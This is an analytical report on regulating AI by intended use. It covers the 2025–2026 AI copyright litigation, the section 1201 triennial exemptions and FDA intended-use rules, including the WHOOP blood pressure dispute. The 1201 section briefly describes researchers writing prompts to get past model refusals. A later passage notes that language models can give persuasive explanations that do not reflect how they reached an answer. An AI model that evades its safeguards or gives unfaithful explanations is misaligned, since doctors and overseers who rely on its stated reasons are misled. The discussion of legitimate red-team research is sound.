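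Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the class action. The settlement covers about 500,000 books, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, or roughly $3,000 a book. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement was approved in July 2026, and calls the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The sum seems a poor guide to the price of a training licence, though, because Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, and the trial was to concern how Anthropic had acquired them. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

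### The OpenAI cases in New York

The largest dispute over training generative models is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say the companies copied their journalism without a licence and used it to build products that compete with it.

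OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. In the authors' cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026), OpenAI said at most 0.00007 percent of logs contained text from the plaintiffs' books, usually a few dozen words.

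OpenAI counts what came out of the model, while the publishers count what went in. On Alsup's reasoning, the output figures would be close to decisive. They would matter less on the Third Circuit's reasoning in ROSS, since ROSS lost even though it never showed its customers a headnote. The denominator in OpenAI's percentages also favors the company, because most people who use ChatGPT are not looking for a newspaper article. It would be more informative to know how often those who were looking for one got what they needed. That would include more than verbatim copying, because a good summary can also spare a reader from opening the article.

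Unlike the California judges, Stein must follow the Second Circuit, which ruled in Google's favour but had earlier ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles for its scientists. In the Texaco case, the court counted lost licence fees as harm where the market for licences was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The publishers can point out that OpenAI agreed in 2023 to license part of the Associated Press's archive for training.

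In a brief supporting OpenAI, the United States (2026) argued that a mistaken reading of fair use would hold back "creative and scientific progress", and it cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. The example shows that a model trained on news can have valuable uses that take nothing from newspapers, but it is little help in judging the uses that do. The Copyright Office had found strong claims of public benefit on both sides and concluded that they did not change the balance.

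The news organisations filed their opposition in October, arguing that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that several outside briefs attack the theory of market dilution. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November. He had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November, and Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) described the question as unsettled across American courts. Piracy may also come up in New York, where Stein let the authors pursue claims over OpenAI's downloads from pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

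### One model, three deployments

Suppose a developer buys a copy of every book and article it needs and trains one model on them without a training licence. It uses the model for internal research, for a search tool that links to its sources, and for a service that writes novels. The table shows how each deployment would probably fare under the three approaches.

| Deployment | U.S. Copyright Office | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
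|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Probably fair | Fair | Probably fair, as little reaches the market |
| Search tool with links | Depends on how far its answers replace the articles | Fair if answers do not reproduce protected text | Depends on evidence of lost readers |
| Novel-writing service | Modestly transformative at best, and dilution counts | Fair if the novels copy nothing protected | Probably unfair if authors can prove dilution |

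A company's internal research usually serves its business in the end, and a research model can later become a product. So although internal research looks like the easiest case because the public never sees the output, the Copyright Office would still ask whether the link between the copying and any profit is too remote to make the use commercial. How the researchers use the model also matters. Studying how it represents grammar has little to do with why anyone wrote the training texts. But if they use it to get answers from technical journals that the company would otherwise have to license, the use begins to resemble Texaco's photocopying, which was also for research.

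The search tool involves a second act of copying. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves current articles and gives them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The Copyright Office judges this copying separately from training. It sees links as more likely to be transformative than summaries, since a link sends the reader to the publisher and a summary may make the visit unnecessary. Most tools offer both. Click-through rates would be useful evidence, but they would not settle the matter, because copyright does not protect facts. If a reader wants only a football score and gets it from the search tool, the newspaper loses a visit but has no copyright claim. The publisher would have to show that the answers replaced its *expression*, and no court has said how long or how close to the original a summary must be before that happens.

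The outcome for the novel-writing service depends on whether dilution counts as market harm. The service aims at the same readers as many of the books the developer copied, and the Copyright Office treats this similarity of purpose as a factor against it. Alsup considered almost the same facts. He accepted that Claude could help people write competing books and still found the training fair. The outcome could also depend on how the service is described, because a tool that helps a novelist revise a draft and a tool that writes a hundred books overnight may use the same model and even the same interface. Sales figures might eventually show the difference, but only after the developer had launched the service.

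### When a new use arrives after training

Copyright law has no settled way to apply these three answers to one act of copying. Suppose the developer starts with research and launches the novel-writing service three years later. If a court judges the training by the new service, copying that seemed lawful for three years was unlawful all along, and the research loses its legal basis too. If the court considers only what the developer intended at the time, the developer can train for research and then switch to the novel-writing service without making the training unlawful.

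The court could instead judge each deployment as a separate act, as the Supreme Court did in *Warhol* when it examined one licence and did not rule on the original prints. That licence, however, involved a new reproduction of an image based on Goldsmith's photograph. A new deployment reproduces the training works only if the model's weights contain copies of them. Alsup assumed that they do because the authors said so, and he did not have to decide the question. If the weights contain no copies, training may be the only copying for a court to judge.

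A permit system would avoid this difficulty because it would apply to each deployment. An authority could allow the research, require the search tool to limit its summaries and refuse the novel-writing service, without ruling on whether the training was lawful. Chhabria described similar flexibility in copyright, where a developer that loses on fair use can often continue if it pays for a licence. But the authority would still have to decide whether competition from new works is a harm, which Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about.

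Some legislatures have written purpose tests for training into statute. The U.S. Copyright Office describes two exceptions in the European Union. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research. The other covers anyone and any purpose, but lets copyright owners opt out. Japan allows copying for AI development as long as the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, as a reader enjoys a novel. Under its guidelines, the exception does not apply if the purpose is even partly enjoyment. A developer in Japan could therefore lose the exception for the whole training run if one of its aims was to generate text similar to the novels it copied, however much research it also planned to do.

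## Permission to bypass digital locks, granted use by use every three years

Japan's exception, like fair use, lets a developer act first and argue about the purpose later, but under one part of American copyright law the government rules on the purpose beforehand. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, makes it unlawful to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD or the software that restricts access to a machine's service menus. DOTmed, a trade site for medical equipment, points out that the ban applies even when the use itself would not infringe copyright. For example, a lecturer who may lawfully show a film clip can still break the law by decrypting the disc to get it.

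Congress added a "fail-safe" for lawful uses, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls it. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses of particular kinds of work, and each exemption lasts until the next round. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists 27 now in force.

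Most exemptions name a kind of work and a purpose, and many also name a kind of user. The owner of a smart television may break its software lock to run other applications, but not to gain unauthorised access to films. College teachers and students may decrypt films to take excerpts for educational purposes. People who fit the description can go ahead without applying, while others have to wait for the next rulemaking round.

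### From petition to rule

The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. In 2024 the Librarian adopted the Register's advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), so in practice the Register made the decision.

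A petition for a new exemption only briefly describes what the petitioner wants to do. The Copyright Office groups similar petitions into classes and publishes them as proposed rules. Supporters then file their full legal case and evidence, opponents answer, and supporters reply without adding new evidence. The Office holds online hearings on whatever is still unclear. In the ninth proceeding, which ended in 2024, it received about 50 submissions at the comment stage, and 41 people representing 19 groups spoke at the hearings.

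| Step | Ninth proceeding | Tenth proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Call for petitions | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Proposed rules | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Last round of comments due | 19 March 2024 | 22 March 2027 |
| Hearings | 16–18 April 2024 | Spring 2027 |
| Exemptions take effect | 28 October 2024 | October 2027 |

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the tenth proceeding, people who want an exemption must prove that the ban is hampering noninfringing uses of a class of works, or probably will within three years. The Register therefore has to decide whether the use would be lawful without the lock. For many petitions, that means predicting how a court would apply fair use to conduct the ban has so far prevented.

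The statute then lists factors to weigh, including whether works remain available for use, both generally and for nonprofit archives, preservation and education, and how the ban affects criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. The fourth factor is how bypassing locks affects "the market for or value of copyrighted works". The Librarian may also consider any other factor that seems appropriate. That would seem to leave room for safety, but a petitioner must still first show that the digital lock prevents a lawful use.

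Renewal is much easier. Under the streamlined process the Office has used since the seventh proceeding, a petitioner writes a paragraph or two and signs a declaration that the facts and the law have not materially changed. Opponents then have to show, with evidence rather than speculation, that the old record is no longer reliable, for example because of a new court ruling or a new business model. If their evidence is sufficient, the Office calls it "meaningful opposition", and the exemption has to go through the full process again.

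An exemption can be renewed on thin evidence, but someone has to petition for the renewal. Supporters of an exemption for nonfiction multimedia e-books testified in several rounds that a Professor Buster was still working on her e-book series. The Office said in 2023 that it would like to hear more about her progress next time, but it still renewed the exemption. By contrast, an exemption that let players with physical disabilities connect alternative controllers to video games lapsed in 2024 because nobody petitioned to renew it, although nothing suggests that the need had gone away.

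### Mining films and books for research

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in a large collection of works. A film scholar studying how camera work changed over fifty years, for example, would need unlocked copies of thousands of films. Authors Alliance, which supported a narrow reading of purpose in the ROSS case, was the lead petitioner for the exemptions that let researchers unlock DVDs and e-books for this work. The Librarian of Congress first granted them in 2021 and expanded them in 2024.

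The person who breaks the lock must be a researcher at a nonprofit university or college, or a student or staff member working under that researcher's direction, and the purpose must be scholarly research and teaching. The institution must own its copies or hold a licence with no time limit. Judge Alsup later drew a similar line in *Bartz* between the books Anthropic had bought and those it had pirated, but he did so after the fact, while the scholars knew the rule before they started.

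The institution must also keep the corpus secure. If it has not agreed on security measures with the copyright owners, it must protect the corpus as well as it protects its own highly confidential information, and describe those measures to an owner who makes a reasonable request. This rule is sensible for organisations that differ a lot in size and equipment, because it is based on a standard each already has a reason to maintain.

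Sharing was the main issue in 2024. Under the 2021 version, a university could open its corpus to researchers elsewhere only to collaborate on a project or replicate its results. A scholar with a new question had to build a new corpus, which meant buying and decrypting the same works again. The Register recommended letting researchers at other nonprofit institutions use an existing corpus for independent work. OpenCasebook's *Week 11*, an online law course reader, describes the wider access as coming "with additional measures". The Register also revised the conditions on security and on when researchers may view the works themselves.

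A permit authority would want to be able to make this kind of adjustment. Independent research at a second university adds little risk if the files stay where they are, but a second set of unlocked files could also leak.

It is less clear how much research the exemption has made possible. Authors Alliance's *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (2024) identifies licence terms that override the exemption. A university that has promised a publisher not to mine its e-books, for example, is still bound by the contract. The report also describes a shortage of legal guidance and a reluctance among institutions to take risks. A cautious university lawyer may reasonably refuse a project that is probably lawful, since the university would bear the consequences of a mistake and gets little of the benefit. Permission for a whole class does not solve this problem, because each institution must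 still decide whether it qualifies.

Changes in the market may also threaten the exemption. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses a possible licensing market for text and data mining. If publishers begin to sell such licences widely, they could cite this market as evidence against renewal.

### The exemption that AI researchers did not get

In the same round, the Register considered an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reports that supporters wanted to study harmful or undesirable outputs, including biased ones. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but it was doubtful whether it covered researchers whose purpose was to find discrimination instead of security flaws, even though the probing might be identical.

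The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Library of Congress (2024) issued the final rule on that basis. Proposals in four other categories succeeded at least in part, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register wrote in the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation that several petitions raised major policy issues about emerging technology, and that many of these issues were beyond the Librarian's authority under section 1201.

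The reasoning depends on how outside researchers test commercial AI systems. They usually work through the company's own service, writing prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. The company can respond by limiting the number of queries or closing the account. The Register concluded that these obstacles came from the companies' control over their platforms and not from the ban on breaking digital locks. An exemption from the ban would therefore not have lifted a query limit or reopened a closed account.

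The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security researchers, had asked for this clarification. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Council was pleased to have official confirmation that these research techniques do not violate section 1201. If the techniques are outside the ban, researchers do not need an exemption, which would expire after three years.

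The win was partial. The Register's view covers only the techniques in the record, and a researcher who had to decrypt a model's files to study them would still face the ban. A court would probably take the view seriously, but it is weaker protection than a regulatory exemption from the ban. It also does not protect researchers from other laws on computer access, or from a company that enforces its terms of service.

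The Register stressed that a refusal under section 1201 is not a judgment on the merits of the activity, and that Congress or other agencies might be able to act where she could not. That is a fair reading of her powers, but an office that can only lift a copyright ban cannot make a company cooperate with its critics. In a letter to the Register about the same proceeding, NTIA (2024) complained that companies use access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, citing, for example, software vendors who resist research into flaws in their products. An AI permit authority that wanted independent testing would need the power to require developers to give testers access, or at least to make access a condition of the developer's own permit.

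### The tenth proceeding

Petitions for the current round were due on 24 August 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced its proposed rules on 28 October, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions. It intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions and has grouped the remaining proposals into ten classes. First comments are due on 7 December and opposition comments on 22 February 2027.

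Those ten classes came from 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter article (Gayed, 2026). The classes it describes concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none is about AI.

AI came up in the renewal of the text and data mining exemptions. The Association of American Publishers had filed comments, and Gayed quotes the Copyright Office's reply that breaking locks "to compile AI model training data sets is permitted by the exemption". The permission covers only people who already qualify for the exemption, so a university scholar may decrypt e-books to train a model for research, but a company may not. The conditions on security and sharing apply to the copies in the corpus, and it is not clear what happens if the scholar later gives the trained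 model to a start-up. Copyright law has the same difficulty when a developer finds a new use for a model after training.

Comments on renewals closed on 28 September, the day before the Third Circuit decided ROSS, so no one could raise that major precedent on AI training in them. The ruling would probably not have changed the outcome for nonprofit scholars, whose purpose is nothing like that of ROSS. The renewed exemptions will run until October 2030.

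The exemption that did not get a quick renewal lets hospitals and independent technicians bypass locks on medical devices to repair them. Device makers challenged it in court and lost on 1 September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that using the software for repair was fair use (Weld, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*). Less than a month later, the manufacturer Philips and the trade association AdvaMed opposed renewal.

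AdvaMed supplied sworn declarations from device executives. According to Gayed, the group argued that diagnostic software and service manuals are separate works from the software that runs the device and have separate locks, and that manufacturers sell or license them separately. The Office decided that the new evidence might make the existing record unreliable and sent the exemption back for full review. The exemption remains in force until October 2027.

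AdvaMed's argument is partly about market effect and has a weakness that also appeared in the ROSS case. Manufacturers can charge for access to servicing software partly because the lock keeps other people out. If losing that revenue counts as harm, the lock is being justified by a market it helped create. Trimedx, an independent servicing company, told the Office that locks had left it to choose between the manufacturer's "inflated costs" and a device that did not work. However, service manuals are real works that cost money to write, and the Office has said only that it wants more evidence.

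A different official may make the final decision in later rounds. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article reprinted by Techdirt, argues that this would make the Office much more political. The same worry would apply to an AI authority, whose decisions would be worth far more money to the companies affected.

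### What an AI permit scheme could borrow

The public record is probably the most useful feature. Petitions, comments and hearing transcripts are published, and the Register has to explain each recommendation, which makes the next decision easier to predict. Even the refusal of the AI exemption helped the researchers who had asked for it, because they could read the reasons. A permit authority for AI would have to keep some material confidential, such as security details, but it could publish the purpose, the conditions and its reasoning.

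Expiry with easy renewal also seems worth copying. An authority that knows a permission will lapse can more safely grant it on incomplete evidence. If the use causes no trouble, the holder can renew it with a page or two of paperwork, and if something has changed, opponents have an occasion to prove it. For AI, though, renewal should probably require more than it does under section 1201. A sworn statement that nothing has changed is reasonable for a DVD player, but it would be hard to believe from a company that had replaced the model behind its service twice since the last renewal. The authority could instead ask for a record of incidents and of changes to the system.

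Conditions tied to the use would also transfer to AI licensing. The text and data mining rules specify, in about a page, who may act, for what purpose, with which copies and under what security. A permit for a hospital to use a model on patient scans could have the same structure.

The three-year cycle would not work for licensing AI. Someone who thought of a new use in September 2026 missed the deadline for this round, and if the next round keeps to the same calendar, they could not get an exemption until October 2030. The cycle suits the Copyright Office, which can hear related proposals together, and the delay may be tolerable for repairing tractors. An AI authority would have to accept applications at any time. It would also need a way to suspend a permit between renewals, which the copyright rulemaking does not provide.

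Exemption by class keeps the Copyright Office's workload small because it never has to examine individual users, but the Office also does not know who is relying on an exemption or whether they meet the conditions. This is acceptable when the worst likely outcome is a leaked collection of films. When a use could injure people, the particular user's competence matters, and exempting a whole class does not test it. An AI scheme could use class permits for low-risk uses with conditions that are easy to check, and examine applicants individually for the rest.

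The choice also affects who pays. A class exemption benefits everyone who fits it, but the petitioner alone pays to assemble the evidence, so people have a reason to leave the work to others. Much of it falls to nonprofits such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, which announced another set of renewal petitions in *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026). An exemption without an organised sponsor can disappear, as the one for disabled players did. Individual permits would give each applicant a reason to pay for its own evidence, but they would suit large companies better than small clinics or charities, which might need a class permit prepared by a public body.

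Under section 1201, the Librarian can exempt people from the ban on bypassing locks, but not from the separate ban on trafficking in the tools for doing so. A hospital may therefore have permission to unlock a scanner while a company that sells it the unlocking software risks breaking the law. Most organisations that want to use AI will similarly depend on a supplier, so a permit for the user may be of little value unless it also specifies what the supplier may provide.

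## Medical products: how the seller's intended use decides what is regulated

Section 1201 exempts users but not the sellers of the tools they need. American medical law does roughly the reverse. The seller of a drug or device needs permission to sell it for a stated purpose, but a doctor may then use it for a different one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants this permission. It decides whether a product is a medical one by its intended use, as shown by the seller's words, design and conduct.

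A product is a medical device if its seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Drugs are defined in much the same way. The same material can therefore be regulated or not, depending on its intended use. The FDA has no jurisdiction over liquid silicone intended for industrial use, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator for injecting it to enlarge parts of people's bodies, and the operator's promises to customers helped to prove the intended use. Most AI-enabled devices on the market needed clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. To get clearance, a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

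### How the FDA infers intent

Under 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), a product's intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it.

When the FDA revised the regulation in 2021, it rejected a commenter's argument that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use, because sellers could then avoid regulation by leaving claims out or printing false ones. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2021) draws on decades of court cases. In one, the government accused sellers of offering balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The balloons had no labels, and the judge thought this might strengthen the case that they were drugs, since buyers could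 learn all they needed to know from the setting. In another, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted all the defendants. Sellers of unapproved peptides now use a similar label, "for research use only".

A seller's claims matter most when the product has no real effect on the body. Honey can legally become a drug if its seller calls it a cure, but a substance that does affect the body can be regulated even if its seller makes no claims. A product's design can also contradict its label. The FDA gives the example of a stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel or duct open, whose size suits a different use from the one on its label.

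Some commenters objected that counting a product's design as evidence of its intended use would discourage products with several uses. The FDA replied that it might not review a software function that a company has built but locked, as long as the company gets any necessary permission before unlocking it. An AI permit scheme could treat easily separated functions the same way. But a language model's ability to discuss symptoms is not a separate function, and a model trained to refuse medical questions will still answer some of them.

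### Off-label use

A doctor who prescribes an approved drug for a purpose missing from its label is using it off-label. The FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while the states regulate doctors (Bodie, 2021, *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*). The manufacturer may not promote the unapproved use (Congressional Research Service, 2009, *FDA Guidance Regarding the Promotion of Off-Label Uses of Drugs*). Doctors also use devices off-label (Klasmeier, 2023, *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use*). An authorised device does not acquire a new intended use merely because the company selling it knows that health professionals use it off-label.

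Off-label prescribing is common. Bodie cites a 2006 study in which 21 percent of prescriptions by office-based doctors were off-label, and strong scientific evidence supported only 27 percent of those. Off-label uses have more support in cancer care. In a 2018 study, researchers examined 451 uses of cancer drugs listed in a reference work that Medicare relies on. More than half were off-label, but the researchers classed 91 percent of these as well accepted. Labels can lag behind medicine because a manufacturer has to pay for the trials needed to add a new use, and it has less reason to run them if doctors already prescribe the drug for that use.

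Licensing only the seller's purpose is tolerable for medical products because the doctor is also accountable. Doctors are trained, can lose their licence, and examine the patient before departing from the label. A use permit for AI could leave similar freedom to a hospital or an engineering firm, but the argument is much weaker for members of the public.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a wristband that tracks sleep, heart rate and exercise. In May 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which uses a model to estimate users' blood pressure each morning from their heart rate and the pattern of blood flow while they slept. WHOOP explains that users calibrate the feature once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The company trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

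The FDA met WHOOP twice that month and sent a formal warning on 14 July. According to the *Warning Letter* (2025), the feature was an unauthorised medical device because a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (low and high blood pressure). The FDA pointed out that it had long treated other blood pressure monitors as devices even when their labels did not mention diagnosis.

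The FDA also used the kinds of evidence listed in the regulation. WHOOP's website had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The display put each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range. In its own article, WHOOP admitted that researchers still know little about how blood pressure affects sleep or athletic performance, which made the wellness purpose less convincing. WHOOP had added disclaimers, but the FDA thought the design outweighed them. The FDA also said that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

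WHOOP's public reply, *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, relied on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes software from the definition of a device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. WHOOP sent the FDA a formal refusal on 4 August and kept selling the feature. In The Boston Globe's *Whoop rolled out a tool that measures blood pressure* (2025), Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, said the company was "playing with fire". The genetic testing company 23andMe eventually gave in after a similar warning in 2013.

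Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticised both the FDA and WHOOP. She argued that the FDA's reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, since weight is inherently associated with obesity. She also objected that the FDA had not said how many people were using the feature to monitor hypertension. But she thought WHOOP's subscription plans undermined its case, because it sold the feature only in its most expensive tier, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical.

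A measurement's link to a disease is too broad a test by itself, because it would also cover scales. The FDA's argument about risk was better. Someone with hypertension who gets a falsely low reading may put off treatment, and untreated hypertension can lead to a stroke or heart failure, often without earlier symptoms. A scale that is off by two kilograms is unlikely to do comparable harm.

### The sensor, the claims or the policy

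On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on wellness products. The new guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), allows a non-invasive sensor to report blood pressure without FDA review if the output is solely for wellness. The seller may not refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, call the product medical-grade, or prompt users to take specific clinical action. Any values that mimic clinical ones must be validated. One of the FDA's examples closely resembles WHOOP's product: a wrist-worn device for assessing activity and recovery that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure.

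The FDA closed the case in June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites both the new guidance and changes to the product and its labelling. MedTech Dive reports that WHOOP had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that users would not mistake them for clinical categories. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual" (*FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*).

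| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Daily estimate from a wrist sensor | No reported change |
| Claims | "Medical-grade" insights | "Medical-grade" removed |
| Display | Coloured gauge with a target range | Dial boundaries adjusted |
| FDA policy | Estimating blood pressure is diagnostic and not low-risk | A validated estimate can be a low-risk wellness function |

The policy seems to have mattered most. In 2025 the FDA said the feature would be too risky for the wellness exemption even if WHOOP intended it only for wellness, so changing the wording could not have been enough. The changes to the product mattered too, since the new guidance also rules out "medical-grade" claims. But the sensor did not need to improve, and the danger of a falsely low reading had not changed.

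The FDA had narrowed what it counted as a risk. Under the new guidance, it considers whether the technology itself might hurt someone, as a laser or a needle might. In an example about exercise trackers, the FDA acknowledges that readings may be inaccurate but does not treat this as a safety risk if the seller makes no claims about disease. The seller's claims therefore help determine both the product's intended use and whether it is low-risk.

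Politics probably contributed. Weeks before the warning, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress that he wanted all Americans to use wearables and named WHOOP among his examples (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025, *Blood Pressure Rising*). The FDA then issued the new guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

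SGI Europe describes the outcome as a precedent under which regulation depends on the seller's intent and the product's interface, and no longer on what the product measures. It is a weak legal precedent because the FDA said only that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". The FDA did not decide whether the feature is a device, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance, which is not legally binding.

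The outcome also affected competition. Karow notes that Apple and Aktiia, a maker of blood pressure monitors, obtained FDA clearance for related products in 2025. They can make medical claims that WHOOP cannot, but a customer comparing wristbands may not notice the difference. WHOOP sold its feature throughout the dispute without paying the cost of clearance. If a permit authority changed its policy after a company defied it, other companies would have a reason to wait instead of applying.

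### Software that advises doctors

The Cures Act also exempts some software that helps professionals make medical decisions, known as clinical decision support. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out four statutory criteria. The seller must intend the software to meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
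3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The fourth criterion, in the statutory wording quoted by Hooper Lundy, is meant to ensure that professionals do not "rely primarily" on the software. Intended use here therefore includes how far the user is meant to rely on the software. A program that suggests a drug may be exempt if it shows the relevant guideline, but may not be if it gives the same advice without reasons.

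The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on the same day as the wellness guidance. The 2022 version had required software to offer several options. According to Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers "to build artificial choice" into tools where clinical guidelines supported only one option. Under the 2026 version, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

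The FDA also stopped treating support for time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* points out that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier. The change on single recommendations is sensible, because adding worse treatments to a list helps nobody. The change on urgent decisions is harder to defend, because a doctor with two minutes to act has little chance to check the software's reasons. Language models make checking even harder, because they can write a persuasive explanation for almost any recommendation, and that explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

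### A chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records. OpenAI promotes it as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments, but says it is not a tool for diagnosis or symptom screening. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that such disclaimers are not enough to avoid FDA regulation.

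Under the regulation on intended use, the argument for regulating ChatGPT Health as a medical device is strong, and the argument for regulating an ordinary chatbot is weaker. The name and advertised uses of ChatGPT Health are evidence of the seller's intent, and so is a feature that accepts medical records. An ordinary chatbot lacks this evidence, though its maker surely knows that people ask it about their symptoms. The protection for companies that merely know about off-label use would not help the maker much, because it covers only health professionals' use of devices that are already authorised or exempt from premarket notification. But knowledge is only one kind of evidence, and how closely a general chatbot resembles a medical device depends on the task. It is more like a medical encyclopaedia when it explains what diabetes is, and more like a blood pressure monitor when it interprets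 one person's blood test.

The two exemptions fit ChatGPT Health badly. The decision support exemption covers advice to professionals, not to patients. The wellness guidance bars sellers from referring to diagnostic thresholds, which are hard to avoid when explaining a cholesterol result. However, the FDA wrote those conditions with wearables in mind, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI.

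The FDA does not appear to have ruled on whether a general chatbot or ChatGPT Health is a device. Commissioner Marty Makary said in January that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can operate without FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. That suggests little interest in enforcement, but an answer about a particular patient's results is information and may also be a diagnosis. *Breaking News* (2026), a reposted health newsletter, reports that the American Medical Association urged Congress in April to make the FDA clarify the boundary and close the loophole for companies that deny any medical purpose.

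Companies that do declare a medical purpose can still bring their products to market. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical device software to use language models that deal directly with patients. UpDoc's platform lets clinicians deploy AI agents, connected to patients' records, for certain patient-care tasks.

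Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a paper the FDA published on 18 August. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA proposes to base its requirements on how clinically significant a device's output is and how independently the device acts. A device would go through a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on a doctor's training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA would assess the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the underlying foundation model. The plan therefore differs from proposals for FDA-style approval of the models themselves.

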